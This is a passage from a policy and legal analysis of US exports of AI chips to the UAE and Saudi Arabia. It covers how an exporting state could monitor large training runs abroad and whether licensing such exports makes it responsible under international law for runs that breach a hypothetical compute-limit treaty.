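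The Emirati embassy describes the system in more ambitious terms, saying it will track every workload and every "token" (one of the small pieces of text that a language model processes). Such a detailed record could reveal a good deal about training. But the embassy says the purpose is to keep out unauthorised users, and the project is still a pilot.

The arrangement is also voluntary. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised it before a House committee as a possible model "on a voluntary basis". If G42 stopped sharing the records, it would apparently not breach any public duty to the United States. The Commerce Department could respond by withdrawing its approval, which might be enough to keep G42 cooperating, but other states could not rely on a bargain between G42 and Washington.

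General US rules still restrict training for certain customers. BIS warns that approval in the UAE does not override its controls on end uses and end users, including those on military and intelligence uses. The November 2026 rule on remote access would also apply if G42 rented enough computing power to a Chinese company. These rules would not have affected the French company's run. Microsoft could have hosted it in the spring of 2026, and no known condition would have required Microsoft to tell BIS.

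### Whether the United States controls Gulf computing power

The Trump administration has argued that American management and security guarantees would protect the chips from diversion. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive a change of leadership at Nvidia. In another article, which the Emirati embassy quotes, he argued that data centers in the Gulf would spread American technology to markets that China might otherwise supply.

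The Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November 2025 approvals as a precedent for regulating such partnerships. A few weeks before G42's approval, a Microsoft executive similarly predicted that Microsoft's work on cybersecurity and physical security could open the way for other companies, possibly including G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025).

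Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the July 2026 rule on the same grounds, arguing that it would strengthen AI security and calling some of the commentary about it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Critics in Congress question both G42's record and the administration's motives. US intelligence concluded in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China later used to improve its air-to-air missiles, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Mattone. The Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, a US export blacklist.

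The missile allegation concerns events before G42's break with Huawei, so it isn't evidence that G42 has broken its current promises. But if it is true, G42 has passed on sensitive technology before, and the public learned of it three years after US intelligence did. That delay is a reason to doubt that other governments would hear promptly about a breach today.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July 2026 decision "corrupt". Entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before President Trump's inauguration. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that Warren wanted Lutnick to testify about the rule. In June 2026, Democratic Senate staff had published a report criticising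 the number of decisions in Abu Dhabi's favour.

These connections could weaken enforcement, though they do not prove that anyone traded chips for money. A government with financial, military and diplomatic reasons to protect a relationship may be slow to punish the other side. In explaining the July rule, BIS praised the UAE for its help during a US military operation against Iran and for investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. BIS would have to set those interests aside to cut off G42 over a suspicious customer.

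BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and the country has its own export-control system. But officials who look for smuggled goods may not notice a customer renting computing power over the internet. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, conditionally supports the Emirati and Saudi partnerships. It says they could become prototypes for others "if implemented effectively", but warns that US institutions may adapt too slowly.

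Some lawmakers want firmer rules. In November 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and checks on how buyers use the chips.

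The two sides mostly disagree about whether chips or computing power will reach Chinese companies, and whether anyone would notice. Even if supporters are right about this, it doesn't show that the United States controls how much training takes place. A data center could keep out every Chinese customer and still host a training run far above the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

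### Emirati and Saudi authority

Emirati officials describe the arrangement as a partnership in which the UAE has accepted strict safeguards. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said of the decision to rely on American technology. After the November 2025 authorization, he stressed the governments' continuing talks and the confidence behind their cooperation (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). An Emirati website called the partnership a "Regulated Technology Environment" (UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025)).

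The embassy compares the AI framework with the two countries' nuclear cooperation under their 2009 section 123 agreement. The comparison favours the UAE's record as a partner, but the AI framework looks thin beside the nuclear agreement, which contains published, binding guarantees. The published framework contains only a working group and a reference to commitments that it does not list.

Accepting these safeguards doesn't mean the UAE has given up authority over its data centers. According to the embassy, G42's monitoring will check compliance with "US or UAE laws", and the May 2025 announcement gives both governments a role in checking customers. In September 2026 Core42 agreed with the UAE's Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud for the government's secret and top-secret work (The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026)). The UAE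 is unlikely to let American officials see everything that happens on such a system, so a treaty that relied on US monitoring could have a gap there.

G42 also wants to host computing for other governments in what it calls "digital embassies". CXO Insight ME explains that the client government would apply its own laws to data and AI systems in another country, and Core42 would enforce the client's rules through a product named Greenshield. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed something similar in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would let foreign governments, and in some cases companies, keep data centers or data in the kingdom under foreign law.

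Suppose Kenya trained a model in a digital embassy in Abu Dhabi. The chips would be there under American export rules, the building would be on Emirati territory, and G42, which might by then be an American company, would run the servers. Kenyan law would govern the training. The UAE could argue that it should not be responsible for the run because it had agreed not to interfere with it. The United States might have no condition requiring anyone to tell it about the run.

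## What an exporting state can learn about training abroad

Applying a compute limit to a training run requires establishing that the run took place, who trained the model, how many operations the run used, and whether other data centers did part of the work. Export paperwork mostly records who is buying the chips, how many, and where they will go. Some US export conditions have also called for information on how a data center uses its chips, but no published condition has required anyone to report the number of operations in a training run.

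### From licence application to inspection

Before the chips leave, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives a licence application that names the buyer and the expected users and gives the model and number of chips. The exporter supplies this information but often depends on the buyer for it. BIS can compare it with company records and intelligence. It can also send an officer to visit the buyer, but rarely does. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 54 such visits in fiscal year 2025, against about 30,500 licence applications processed in calendar year 2025.

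The most detailed published questions about how exported chips will be used are in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers H200-class chips for China. The applicant must list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also confirm that nobody will pass the weights of models trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. BIS doesn't ask how many models the customers will train or how large those models will be.

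Approved companies in the UAE no longer have to apply for licences. According to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, about 50 fewer licence applications are expected each year across all kinds of goods.

The US government's export-filing system records what leaves the country and who is due to receive it. A server built in Taiwan and shipped straight to Abu Dhabi doesn't appear in the system because it never passes through the United States. Nvidia may not know where the server went either, because it sells many of its chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that the end users are "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

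Chips can be counted once they are installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The count doesn't prove where the other 50,000 were, but it gives investigators a reason to look into the difference.

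Periodic reports can include more about how chips are used, as they did under the October 2024 data-center program, but they arrive late. Under the version in the Federal Register, a data center had until 15 July to report on January to June, and until 15 January to report on the rest of the year. If the French company had trained its model in April 2026 at a data center in the program, BIS might not have learned of it until July. The run would have passed the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 operations on its third day. Half-yearly reports could work for a yearly allowance, but they are far too slow to stop a run.

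| Step | What the exporting state learns | Source | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Buyer, expected users, model and number of chips | Exporter, partly relying on the buyer | Company records, intelligence, a visit |
| Delivery | Date, quantity and recipient | Exporter | The host state's import records |
| Installation | Whether the chips are on site | Operator or visiting officer | Serial numbers |
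| Periodic report | Chips held and, under some conditions, customers and their uses | Operator | Bills, usage logs, electricity use |
| Inspection | Whether the operator's records match its equipment | Officers on site | Interviews with customers, repeat visits |

A customer list usually identifies the developer, unless the developer rented through a reseller. None of these steps would necessarily show whether a training run continued in another country.

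### How much training the chips could do

An exporting state that knows only the number and type of chips can estimate their capacity with the same calculation used for the French company's run. It has to assume how long the chips run and their utilization, the share of peak speed they reach in practice.

Microsoft's licences for the UAE covered the equivalent of 81,900 A100s. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 90 days of work gives:

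81,900 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.9 × 10^25 operations

G42 and Humain each received permission to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell processor of this type does about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, also in 16-bit arithmetic:

35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations

The second result doubles if "GB300" means a module of two processors. It also doubles if the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips do twice as fast. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

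At these speeds, Microsoft's chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 27 hours, and G42's in about eight.

These figures assume the chips spend all 90 days on training. The strict maximum, at 100% utilization, is two and a half times higher. Actual training is probably far lower, since Microsoft's chips in the UAE mostly run finished models.

An exporting state also can't tell from the total how large any single run was. Microsoft's 7.9 × 10^25 operations could be one run or 7,900 runs of just under 10^22 each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the single large run but leave the smaller ones unrestricted.

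A run can also be larger than any one site's records show. Suppose a developer does 6 × 10^23 operations on the same model in each of Abu Dhabi, Jakarta and Paris. Each site is below the ban threshold, but the whole run, at 1.8 × 10^24, is well above it. If all three data centers used American chips, the United States could in principle add up the work, but only if someone told it that the three customers were training the same model. If the Jakarta site used Huawei chips, US export conditions would not apply to that third of the run.

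Capacity estimates are more useful for ruling out training runs than for confirming them. A data center with 100 H100s can do at most about 7.7 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, so it can't have hosted a banned run by itself in that time. The exporting state can rely on this conclusion only if it is confident that the data center has only 100 chips.

### Enforcement staff and end-use checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them after shipment. In a post-shipment check, an officer visits the user to see whether the goods are there and the user is complying with the licence. BIS then rates the check favorable, unfavorable or unverified. It uses "unverified" when, for example, the user won't cooperate or the officer can't get into the building.

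These checks cover all kinds of controlled goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio understates BIS's enforcement because officers concentrate on risky shipments, and it doesn't show how often they check AI chips.

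The audit's other findings are harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks BIS selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its records, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers found out only when the auditors told them. In 13 cases, staff had not put a company on a watch list after an unsatisfactory check. An earlier Commerce Department Office of Inspector General report (2026) on exports to Russia and Belarus had found that BIS lacked detailed procedures for end-use checks. BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations.

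BIS also has few people abroad. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". BIS had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials overseas, and the administration was asking Congress for 669 and 65. A year earlier, he had said there were 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* describes a single officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers send many AI chips.

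Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the leadership of BIS for licensing delays in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She noted that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But BIS reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before the current administration. BIS has become tougher on violators, raising its penalties from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025.

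More officers would help BIS find missing chips, but they wouldn't necessarily learn more about training. An officer could find all ten thousand H100s in their racks in Abu Dhabi, see no sign of a prohibited user, and give the operator a favorable rating, even if the chips had just finished a training run thirteen times over the draft treaty's limit.

### Chips that never reached their stated destination

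In December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips were reaching China this way. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

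Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, and it reached these figures in two ways:

- It added up chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade.
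- It multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles.

The first method depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows. The second draws on an earlier model by the American think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The broad agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker evidence of their accuracy than if the researchers had worked independently.

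The largest criminal case concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including one of the company's co-founders, with conspiring to send the servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. None had been convicted at the time of BIS's annual report.

Customs records offer another way to look for diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is large, but it isn't proof of smuggling, because countries often value and classify goods differently. Using trade and company records, C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

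At 40% utilization, 660,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, roughly 25 times as many as Microsoft's chips in the UAE could. Their owners are probably scattered and couldn't combine them in one training run. Still, US export records may list many of these chips in Malaysia or Singapore while developers use them in China.

Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out Chinese customers who rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without a scheme for identifying customers. BIS's November 2026 rule requires data centers to investigate their customers. That should help, but the government could identify a customer and still not know how much training it does.

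### Checking where a chip is

Software could help the exporting state check whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Abu Dhabi receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and probably less than 1,000, since signals travel more slowly in optical cables. A chip in Shanghai would take at least 40 milliseconds to reply.

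A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if someone has copied its key or tampered with the hardware. Errors should therefore mostly be false alarms. Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that false alarms would waste the time of both companies and BIS, which would have to investigate each report. He preferred better paperwork and more end-use checks.

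Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps detect smuggling by verifying the identity and location of chips. He added that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers would presumably be among the least willing to accept it, so a voluntary system is most likely to miss smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three possible mechanisms: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The choice matters because a signed statement from the owner adds little to what a licence application already contains.

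The US chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia didn't put this in writing and hasn't confirmed his account. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

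Location checks would help with a compute limit by making the count of chips in each country, and therefore every capacity estimate, more reliable. They would not show what the chips were doing. Throughout the French company's run, the checks would have shown only that its chips were in Abu Dhabi.

### Conditions that would reveal a training run

The most direct remedy is to require operators to report large training runs. In 2024, according to Mondaq, BIS proposed that AI developers report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. A Commerce Department proposal that year would have required cloud companies to report the estimated number of operations in some foreign customers' training runs. An export condition could require similar reports from any operator that receives controlled chips, including one headquartered in Abu Dhabi.

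The operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not how many operations the run took or whether other data centers contributed. The developer knows both, so a useful condition would make the operator obtain a declaration from the developer before renting out a large cluster, and another when the run ends. The declaration would have to cover all of the model's training, including any done elsewhere, or developers could avoid the duty by splitting their runs.

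The exporting state could then compare the two accounts. The French company rented ten thousand H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have done about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the company declares 1.3 × 10^25, the chips ran at about half of full speed, which is believable. If it declares 2 × 10^24, it used less than 8% of the capacity it rented, and an inspector should ask why.

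The comparison would not expose a company that falsely claimed to have spent most of the month on inference, because chip-hours alone don't show what the chips were used for. That is a reason to make operators keep detailed usage records, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. Large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while inference tends to use smaller groups that work separately. Records of network traffic and electricity use can therefore help distinguish training from inference without revealing the model or its training data. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which looks like inference.

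Inspectors would have to confirm that the training records were complete and came from the chips in the building, which is more technical work than counting servers. The 2027 budget request includes 38 new positions for engineers, technical experts and others to support BIS's licensing and enforcement work. That is a small number if the same staff also had to examine training records from dozens of countries.

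A reporting threshold would have to balance coverage against workload. If it were 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval and monitoring, the French company's cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes at 40% utilization, and almost every serious experiment would have to be reported. A threshold of 10^24 would be much easier to manage, but developers might try to pass off one large run as several unrelated small ones.

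The United States could use reports, records and inspections together to learn most of what it would need to know for a compute limit about training runs at cooperative data centers. These sources would reveal nothing about smuggled chips. They would also miss data centers in allied countries unless the United States changed its rules or a treaty required the same reports there, because chips in those countries generally need no licence to which BIS could attach the conditions.

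### Commercial secrecy and the host state

Developers have good reasons to object. The size and timing of a training run can show a competitor how much a company is spending and when to expect its next model. The French company might be especially unwilling to give these details to the US government, which works closely with the company's American rivals. A cloud company that passed on such details could also lose customers to a provider whose chips carry no such conditions.

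Narrower reports would meet part of this objection. The operator could report only that a run fell between, say, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and keep the exact figures for an inspector to examine if the report seemed doubtful. An international body could receive the reports instead of BIS. Neither arrangement would remove the risk of leaks, but governments already handle confidential company information in tax and competition cases.

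Host states object that inspections could expose government secrets as well as commercial ones. Core42's planned cloud for the Emirati government, for example, would hold both. Usage records could reveal when a ministry or an army was building a new system, even if inspectors never saw the system itself. US officials can't inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent, even if the operator has promised to allow it.

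The host could send its own inspectors and share their findings. The host would accept this more readily, but the exporting state would have to rely on a government that may want the data center to succeed. Joint inspections are probably the better compromise, with separate arrangements for secret government systems. The UAE has already supported G42's plan to give Washington continuous evidence about its chips, so it is evidently willing to negotiate over its objections to monitoring, at least while it wants more chips.

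The exporting state may also have doubts about such reports, because what a state knows can affect whether it is responsible under international law. At present the United States can plausibly say that it didn't know about the French company's run, which it couldn't do if it had a report on file.

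## Whether an export licence makes a state responsible in international law

Knowing about a training run would not by itself make the United States responsible for it. The general rules on state responsibility are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treats several as binding on all states. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints the articles with the Commission's explanations and the main decisions that cite them.

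Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation binding on it. The state need not have intended harm, and another state need not have suffered damage, unless the obligation itself requires it.

A chip licence easily meets the first requirement, because BIS is part of the US government and its decisions are therefore acts of the United States under Article 4. It does not meet the second, because no rule of international law yet limits AI training or requires states to control chip exports for that purpose. The French company's training run in Abu Dhabi therefore did not breach any state's obligations. A later treaty would not ordinarily change that, because an obligation must bind the state at the time of the conduct.

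Suppose instead that France, the UAE and the United States had already joined a treaty banning training runs above 10^24 operations, and that the treaty did not specify which state is responsible for a private company's run. The company would not be in breach, because the treaty binds only states. To hold the United States responsible, another government would have to show that the run was an act of the United States, that the United States helped another state break the limit, or that the United States breached a duty of its own.

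### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

International law does not ordinarily treat private conduct as a state's own. The Commission explains that limiting state responsibility in this way respects the independence of people acting on their own account. Private conduct also does not become a state's own just because the state's decision helped to cause it. The chips could not have gone to Abu Dhabi without a US licence, but that only makes the licence one cause of the training run.

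Article 5 makes an exception for companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a private firm guards a prison, for example, the state may be responsible for how the firm detains and disciplines prisoners. The exception covers only a company's use of that authority. When a railway company has police powers, its policing counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not.

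A chip licence gives an operator permission but does not give it public power. The Commission explains that a law does not confer such power merely by permitting an activity as part of general regulation. Someone could argue that an operator exercises public power when it screens customers under BIS's rules. Even then, only the screening would be public, and renting out the chips would remain a commercial activity, like selling train tickets.

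Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In its explanation, the Commission describes the attribution of conduct "in fact authorized" by a state as widely accepted. "Authorized" probably means something closer to "commissioned" here, because the examples that follow are of people whom a state recruits to support its forces or sends on missions abroad. A critic of the United States could still cite the sentence, since a licence is an authorisation in the everyday sense. But if permission were enough, states would also be responsible for the conduct of every driver they license.

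### Effective control of a training run

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped them choose targets. Nicaragua argued that the contras' abuses were therefore American acts. The Court disagreed, holding that general control over a force that depended heavily on American support did not prove that the United States had directed the abuses. The United States would have been responsible for the abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. It was still responsible for its own support of the contras.

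The Court applied the same test in 2007 in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had meanwhile proposed a looser test of "overall control", which a state could meet by supporting an armed group and taking part in its planning, without directing each operation. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility because it stretched the necessary connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had to show that Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation concerned, and it could not.

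For a compute limit, the equivalent of an operation is probably a single training run. US export conditions can restrict who uses the chips and require operators to file reports, and BIS can inspect sites or stop further deliveries. But BIS doesn't decide whether a run starts, choose its size or design the model. Its connection to the French company's run is much weaker than the US government's connection to the contras, whom it armed and paid.

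A power that a state does not use is even weaker ground for holding it responsible. In the Brown case of 1923, an arbitral tribunal declined to hold Great Britain responsible for a wrong by the South African Republic, although Britain was formally the dominant power over the republic. There was no evidence that Britain had ever tried to interfere in the republic's internal administration. A later commission held Italy responsible for requisitioning property in Sicily during the Allied occupation, because no Allied authority had intervened.

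Those disputes concerned one state's control over another, which Article 17 covers. Still, it would be odd to judge a regulator of private companies more strictly than an occupying army. The Commission also explains that control under Article 17 means more than "the exercise of oversight", which describes reports and inspections well.

A training run abroad could count as an act of the United States if the US government ordered it. For example, if the Defense Department told Microsoft to train a military model in Abu Dhabi using 10^25 operations, Microsoft would be acting on US instructions and the run would be attributed to the United States.

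The question is harder if the state approves individual training runs. Suppose every run above 10^24 operations needed BIS's approval, and BIS approved the French company's. BIS would know exactly what it was permitting, but the company would still have chosen to carry out the run. It would be more natural to hold the United States responsible for the approval than for the run.

The same rules protect the UAE. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser, but a company's commercial conduct does not become an act of the state just because the government owns or influences the company. A training run would be attributable to the UAE only if the government used its position to bring about that particular run.

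Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran. Approving of private conduct or benefiting from it is not usually enough. The US government could therefore praise the French company's model, or even buy it, without adopting the training run that produced it.

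### Helping another state to break the limit

Article 16 makes a state responsible if it aids or assists another state's wrongful act. Moynihan (2016) gives several examples of disputes about such help. One is whether states broke the law by letting the forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 use their territory or airspace. Supplying equipment can also count as assistance. In 1984, Iran protested that Britain had supplied Iraq with chemical weapons, and Britain denied it.

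The help need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the wrongful act. Ten thousand H100s would easily meet that test, because the entire training run took place on them. The other requirements are much harder to meet.

A state is responsible for assisting a wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. The Commission explains that a state providing material aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. When BIS licenses chips, it usually knows who is buying them and how many, but the buyer may use them for years on training runs that nobody has planned yet, so BIS probably knows too little to meet this test. It could know enough if the licence application described a run of 10^25 operations, or if it approved more chips for a site after learning that the site hosted banned runs.

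Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must also intend to help with the wrongful act. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the Commission's explanation requires that the state give its aid "with a view to facilitating" the act.

The disagreement goes back to the drafting of the rule. One member of the International Law Commission argued that intent made an offence worse, but that nobody should have to prove it because doing so would be very difficult. Another member saw no need to emphasise intent, since states take decisions knowingly. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Aiding and Assisting*, which summarises Moynihan's paper, still treats the required degree of knowledge or intent as a difficult issue.

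Most chip cases could depend on whether Article 16 requires purpose or only knowledge. A government that exports chips may want revenue, influence or an advantage over Chinese suppliers, but it seldom wants the buyer to break a compute limit. If purpose is required, Article 16 would almost never apply to such a government. If knowledge is enough, it could apply whenever the government licensed chips for a training run that it knew would break the limit. Some lawyers take a middle position, treating near-certain knowledge as a form of intent.

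The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the assisting state committed it, so Article 16 can apply only if the limit binds both states.

| States bound by the limit | Could the United States be responsible for assisting the UAE? |
| --- | --- |
| The UAE and the United States | Yes, if it meets the other requirements |
| Only the UAE | No, because the same run would not breach any US obligation |
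| Only the United States | No, because the UAE would have done nothing wrongful |

An exporting state could therefore stay out of the treaty, sell chips to a member for training runs that the treaty bans, and not be responsible under Article 16.

The biggest difficulty is that Article 16 covers help to states, and the French company is not a state. For the same reason, the ICJ noted in the Srebrenica case that the article was not directly relevant to Serbia's support for Bosnian Serb forces. The court still used the article's idea of assistance to interpret the Genocide Convention's ban on complicity. Just Security, a law and policy website, has examined whether Article 16 also covers help to armed groups. Applying it to a cloud company's customer would extend it much further.

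If the treaty required each state to prevent banned runs on its territory, the UAE's failure to do so would be a wrongful act by a state. A critic might argue that the United States assisted that act by allowing the chip exports. But the chips helped the company train its model and did little to help the UAE neglect its supervision.

Article 16 fits better when the host government is also the developer. The UAE's armed forces no longer need a US licence to receive AI chips. If they used those chips for a training run above the limit, the UAE itself would be in breach, because its armed forces are an organ of the state. The United States might then be responsible for assisting the breach if US officials had known about the plan and allowed the shipment.

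Even then, the United States would be responsible only for its help, not for everything the UAE did. The ICJ might also be unable to hear the case. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, from a 1954 case, the Court will not judge one state if it would first have to decide whether an absent state had broken the law. If the UAE did not consent to the proceedings, the Court probably could not decide whether the United States had assisted it, although other governments could still protest.

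### The exporting state's duty of care

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent private conduct even though the conduct is not its own. Lawyers usually call the duty to prevent such conduct a duty of due diligence. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the US embassy even before its leaders endorsed the seizure. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The Court did not need to find that Albania had laid the mines.

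In the Srebrenica judgment, the ICJ found that the genocide was not Serbia's act and that Serbia was not complicit in it, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it. How much a state had to do depended partly on its ability to influence the people likely to commit genocide. The duty began when the state learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and it did not require the state to succeed.

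An exporting state with a similar duty would have to take reasonable steps to keep its chips out of banned training runs. It might ask buyers about their plans, require reports and respond to warnings. The Genocide Convention explicitly requires states to prevent genocide, but no treaty or general rule imposes an equivalent duty for AI training. The precedents mainly show how a court might apply such a duty if states created one.

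### Arms exports and fossil-fuel licences

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is probably the closest model. Its members must not authorise an arms export if they know at the time that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, they must assess the risk of serious violations, consider measures that could reduce it, and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains. An exporting state that skips the assessment breaks the treaty whatever the buyer later does. The treaty covers conventional weapons, not AI chips, and the United States has signed but never ratified it.

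Nicaragua has brought a case against Germany over its arms exports to Israel. The ICJ (2024) noted that the Arms Trade Treaty binds Germany, and that at least two German ministries consider licence applications. Exporters need two licences for "war weapons" and one for other military equipment. The Court also observed that the German government makes an assessment for every licence it grants, a point Lawfare highlights. By fifteen votes to one, the Court declined to issue the emergency orders Nicaragua requested.

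Germany's licensing process seems to have counted in its favour, which should encourage governments to review chip exports carefully. But in its order the Court also reminded all states of their duties when they supply arms to parties to a conflict. GPIL's *The International Court of Justice Severely Limits Germany’s Ability to Transfer Arms*, from a University of Bonn project on German legal practice, argues that the order restricts German exports.

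The Court has not decided whether Germany broke the law. It held hearings on Germany's preliminary objections in September 2026, but the arguments went well beyond admissibility (Goldmann, *Empty Promises*, 2026). Nicaragua accused Germany of "facilitating" genocide; Israel is not a party to the proceedings (Naharnet, *Nicaragua tells top UN court Germany is violating international law*, 2026). Germany denies the accusation and wants the Court to dismiss the case (Reuters, *Nicaragua accuses Germany at UN court of enabling Gaza genocide*, 2026).

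Even if the ruling went against Germany, its case would differ greatly from one about AI chips. Germany is supplying weapons to a state, and the Genocide Convention already binds it. The French company is a private customer, and training a model is not unlawful in itself.

A British case concerned parts for F-35 fighter jets. Under Britain's export criteria, ministers should refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that someone might use the goods for a serious violation of humanitarian law. In September 2024 they found such a risk in Gaza and suspended about 30 licences for exports to Israel. They exempted F-35 parts they could not identify as going to Israel, including those for an international pool from which Israel can draw spares. Ministers argued that stopping these parts would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and endanger international security.

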